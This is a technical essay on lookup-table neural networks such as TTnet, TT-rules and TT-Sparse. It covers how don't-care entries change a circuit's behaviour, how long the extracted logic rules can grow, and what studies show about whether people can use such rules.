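Changing unseen entries is risky for inputs that differ from both the training and the test data. For example, an MNIST neuron might read six two-bit pixels at the edge of the image that are blank in every training example. The training data then uses only one of the neuron's 4,096 table entries, and ReducedLUT may change the other 4,095. If the camera moves slightly and part of a digit appears at the edge, the neuron outputs whatever value made its table easiest to compress.

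The trained formula isn't reliable there either. If blank pixels count as zero, the data never adjust their weights, which depend on their random starting values and on any penalty applied during training. But a faint mark on one pixel changes a weighted sum only slightly, whereas after compression a faint mark and a bright one can produce unrelated outputs.

A changed output can also affect later layers. It may change the address that a table in the next layer receives, and the new address may select another altered entry. In the MNIST network, each output of the second and third layers goes to six tables on average. The final network may still average out a few such errors, as it does with random bit flips, but an unfamiliar input can reach altered entries in many tables at once.

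Changing unseen entries also means that the circuit no longer exactly matches the trained network, so anything proved about the network holds for the circuit only on inputs that address seen entries in every table. Costamagna and De Micheli distinguish don't-cares from don't-knows. An unseen entry is treated as a don't-care to save hardware, but it is a don't-know if the network will receive new kinds of input.

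Neither the NullaNet paper nor the ReducedLUT paper tests the altered networks on shifted or corrupted inputs, and the bit-flip study corrupts only the stored tables. A first test, without labels, could shift the MNIST images by a few pixels, run them through the original and compressed circuits, and count how often the two disagree. Labels would then show which circuit is right more often, and so whether the trained values in unseen entries are worth keeping.

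## How long the rules read from a table become

People usually explain a table by converting it into a short sum of products, because few would read 64 rows line by line. The minimum length of this rule depends on the number of inputs and on which entries are 1.

### From a table to a short rule

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm is the standard method for finding the shortest sum of products. Suppose a four-input table outputs 1 at six addresses: 0011, 0111, 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011. A rule with one AND per address has six ANDs of four literals each (a literal is an input bit or its negation), or 24 literals in total.

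The algorithm first merges addresses that differ in a single bit. It merges 1000 and 1001 into 100–, where the dash stands for either value, and 1010 and 1011 into 101–. These two differ in only one bit as well, so they merge into 10––. When nothing more can merge, three patterns remain:

| Pattern | Addresses | AND | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–– | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | x₁ AND NOT x₂ | Yes, nothing else covers 1000 |
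| 0–11 | 0011, 0111 | NOT x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄ | Yes, nothing else covers 0111 |
| –011 | 0011, 1011 | NOT x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄ | No, the other two cover both |

The algorithm then drops the pattern it doesn't need, which leaves

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄).

The output is 1 when x₁ is on and x₂ is off, or when x₁ is off and x₃ and x₄ are both on. This rule has five literals instead of 24.

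### The longest possible rules

No AND terms can merge if no two addresses that store a 1 differ in exactly one bit. Parity is such a function, because flipping any bit turns an odd number of ones into an even number. Each of its 2^(n−1) addresses with an odd number of ones therefore needs its own AND of all n bits.

No table needs more ANDs than parity. The addresses form 2^(n−1) pairs that differ only in the last bit, and one AND per pair is enough to cover its 1s. Each AND has at most n literals, so the longest rule for n inputs has n × 2^(n−1) literals. Parity, like majority, is still easy to describe in words.

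Weighted sums cannot compute parity, and their rules have a lower maximum length, 20 ANDs at six inputs. In *TT-Sparse*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) measured how close trained neurons come to this maximum. Their model has one layer of weighted-sum neurons, each of which learns which yes/no features to read. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs and the original features. They trained the model on 28 datasets, including medical records and loan applications. All three researchers work with a company that uses the method commercially.

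| Inputs | Most ANDs, any table | Most ANDs, weighted sum | Average ANDs, trained | Most literals, any table | Average literals, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2.3 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 3.6 | 80 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 32 | 20 | 5.7 | 192 | 19.2 |
| 9 | 256 | 126 | – | 2,304 | – |
| 12 | 2,048 | 924 | – | 24,576 | – |

The trained rules are far shorter than the limits, but their average length still nearly doubles with each added input. Limiting the number of inputs therefore prevents extremely long rules but doesn't make the rest short. Irregular tables, like those of the jet networks, would give much longer rules than the tables of these neurons do.

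Soegeng and colleagues also tested neurons that can compute any function of their inputs. On average, these made the complete rule set 43 literals longer on two-class tasks and 21 longer on tasks with more classes, but 37 shorter when predicting a number. The unrestricted neurons were less accurate on 24 of 27 datasets, so restricting neurons to weighted sums did not generally reduce accuracy on this kind of data.

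### Truth Table Net and its rule model

Truth Table Net (TTnet) is a convolutional network whose filters are small enough to write out as lookup tables. Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Table Net*, build each filter as a two-layer network with ordinary weights inside but one-bit inputs and outputs. They normally limit a filter to 16 input bits, which gives a table of 65,536 entries. They can find the shortest formula for a table with up to 12 input bits. For larger tables, they use a compact formula that may not be the shortest.

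Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with filter size, from 77.5% with four-bit filters to 81.2% with eight bits, 84.3% with 12 and 86.0% with 16. These networks begin with an ordinary convolutional layer, so the tables perform only part of the computation.

Benamira and colleagues adapted TTnet into a rule model called TT-rules. It has one layer of filters with at most nine inputs each, followed by a weighted vote. Each filter slides along the list of features, so a single table produces a separate rule at every position. The next table compares two versions of TT-rules with a generalised linear rule model, which adds up weighted rules, on the Compas (reoffending), Adult (income above $50,000) and HELOC (home-equity loans) datasets. Length is the combined size of all the rules.

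| Model | Compas: accuracy, rules, length | Adult: accuracy, rules, length | HELOC: accuracy, rules, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT-rules, large | 68.7%, 42, 4,893 | 85.1%, 288, 22,896 | 73.3%, 807, 103,763 |
| TT-rules, small | 66.4%, 13, 155 | 84.2%, 130, 673 | 72.7%, 82, 574 |
| Generalised linear rules | 68.5%, 16, 20 | 85.2%, 16, 23 | 73.2%, 104, 104 |

The large version's rules average between 80 and 129 in length, so even a single rule can be hard to follow. The small version's rules average between 5 and 12, but it is 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate. The generalised linear model is about as accurate as the large version and much shorter than either, and Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that it offers the better trade-off. However, it cannot handle more than two classes and failed to converge on their largest datasets.

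They also report that TT-rules compares well with decision trees, but the lengths they give for the trees seem inflated. On Adult, the tree has 398 rules with a total length of 316,410, or 795 per rule. A binary tree with 398 leaves has 795 nodes, so each rule's length seems to count every node in the tree.

TT-rules can match larger models on some tasks. On the Adult dataset, its AUC is 0.906, compared with 0.902 for a dense network and 0.913 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On a three-class task about hospital patients with diabetes, its accuracy is 58.4%, compared with 60.3% for the dense network.

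The number of rules can vary widely between health datasets. In *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin, 2023), the model needed 24 rules for a breast cancer dataset, but 1,064 and 9,472 for two gene datasets with more than 20,000 features each. With 9,472 rules, its AUC was 0.835, barely above the 0.833 of a plain linear model.

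### Impossible combinations and unseen ones

Don't-care entries can shorten a rule without changing any answer if their input combinations are impossible. In an example from Benamira and colleagues, a filter's four inputs are, in order, went to university, married, born in the US and born in the UK. The filter outputs 1 only at address 0001, so the full rule is "did not go to university, not married, not born in the US and born in the UK". Nobody is born in both countries, so the rule can leave out "not born in the US".

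Addresses 0011, 0111, 1011 and 1111 would mean that someone was born in both countries. Once these entries are free to take either value, the minimiser can set 0011 to 1 and merge it with 0001, which leaves the rule "born in the UK, did not go to university, not married". The same filter also reads whether someone is male, went to university, is married and was born in the US. All 16 combinations of these four facts are possible, so the rule for them keeps its four conditions.

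Software can find such impossible combinations automatically when several features encode the answer to one question. Benamira and colleagues also merge tables that are nearly identical or nearly opposite into one, which can change some answers. Together, the two steps shortened the small Compas model from 343 to 155 with no loss of accuracy. A model for the diabetes data shrank from about 22,000 to 15,000 and lost 0.9 points of accuracy.

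Soegeng and colleagues go further and treat every combination missing from the training data as a don't-care. At six inputs, this shortens the average rule from 19.2 literals to 7.1. Some of the missing combinations are impossible because the model uses thermometer codes and mutually exclusive categories. Others may just be rare, and the published averages do not separate the two.

Freeing a rare combination can change what the rule claims. Suppose address 1111 never occurs in training in the four-input example above, where the trained table outputs 0. If the entry is free, the minimiser can merge 0011, 0111, 1011 and 1111 into x₃ AND x₄, and the rule becomes

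(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄).

The simplified rule is one literal shorter, but it now applies whenever x₃ and x₄ are both on, regardless of the other inputs. This includes the case where all four inputs are on, which appears in no training example and for which the trained table gives the opposite answer. A reader cannot tell from the rule that no training data supports it in that case.

Soegeng and colleagues suggest that the simplification also acts as regularisation, helping the model on new data, but they report no accuracy comparison with and without it. It would be safer to free only the impossible combinations and list the unseen ones beside the rule.

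### From readable tables to a readable network

In TT-rules and TT-Sparse, every table takes named features as inputs. In a deeper network, later tables take the outputs of earlier ones, so a rule might be "signal 17 and not signal 402". This rule is short, but the reader can't understand it without working out what those unnamed signals mean.

Replacing each signal with its own rule removes the unnamed signals but makes the result extremely long. Suppose every table's rule has six ANDs of three literals each, close to the six-input averages above. Each second-layer AND combines three signals with six alternatives each, so it expands into as many as 6³ = 216 ANDs over the original features. The whole second-layer rule can therefore have up to 1,296 ANDs, and a third-layer rule up to 13 billion. Simplification would remove many of these, but a person would still have to interpret the rest.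 Where adders combine the tables, no single table contains a neuron's whole rule.

TTnet's published circuits are also far too large to read. Its smaller MNIST network, with six-bit filters, reaches 97.4% accuracy and uses 34,000 gates, not counting the final layer. A CIFAR-10 network with 12-bit filters reaches 70.8% and uses 189 million gates. There are far fewer distinct rules than these totals suggest, because convolutional networks repeat each filter's circuit at many positions. But the reader would still have to work out how the rules interact.

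Software can still analyze a circuit that people can't read. Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues used a general logic solver to check whether small changes to an image could alter TTnet's answer. On MNIST, this took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 96 seconds for a leading verification program applied to conventional networks. The comparison is rough because the two methods checked different networks. The solver can prove that an answer is stable without explaining why the network gives it.

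### Whether people can use the rules

Nobody seems to have published a study of how well people can use rules from lookup-table networks. The papers on TT-rules and TT-Sparse measure readability by counting rules and conditions.

The closest evidence comes from handwritten rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing a fact would affect it. The analysis covers 367 people who had passed a practice test.

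Each additional line added about one second to the response time, while each newly defined concept added about six. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept where it was used instead of defining it separately and referring to it by name. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions told people to put accuracy before speed.

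A signal from an earlier table is like a newly defined concept, so adding layers may make a network harder to follow than adding rules does. But the study used at most ten lines of rules and five concepts, whereas table networks can have thousands of signals.

Soegeng and colleagues treat 50 literals as the limit of what people can understand and credit this number to another 2019 paper by Lage's group. The report on the alien experiments contains no such limit. By that standard, Soegeng's models would be too long on 20 of 28 datasets. The heart disease model has only 11 literals and slightly outperforms a leading conventional network. On a forest cover dataset, the model has 194 literals and an AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.980 for the conventional network.

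Other studies of rule-based models also find that people can use compact rules more quickly. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students made predictions with several models, and the most compact one took them less than half as long as two older methods did. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), participants used rules describing a trained model's behaviour to answer questions about it. They answered most questions correctly but needed extra time when they had to compare several rules.

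*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), however, reports that people found longer rules more plausible on two datasets, and that shorter rules had no general advantage. Asking people how plausible a rule seems is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can use it.

In one example of people using rules from tables, Benamira and colleagues edited a small TT-rules model for the Adult data by hand and added a rule of their own, which raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%. They had designed the method and chosen a model small enough to fit in a diagram, so the result is weak evidence of how other people would manage with a larger one.
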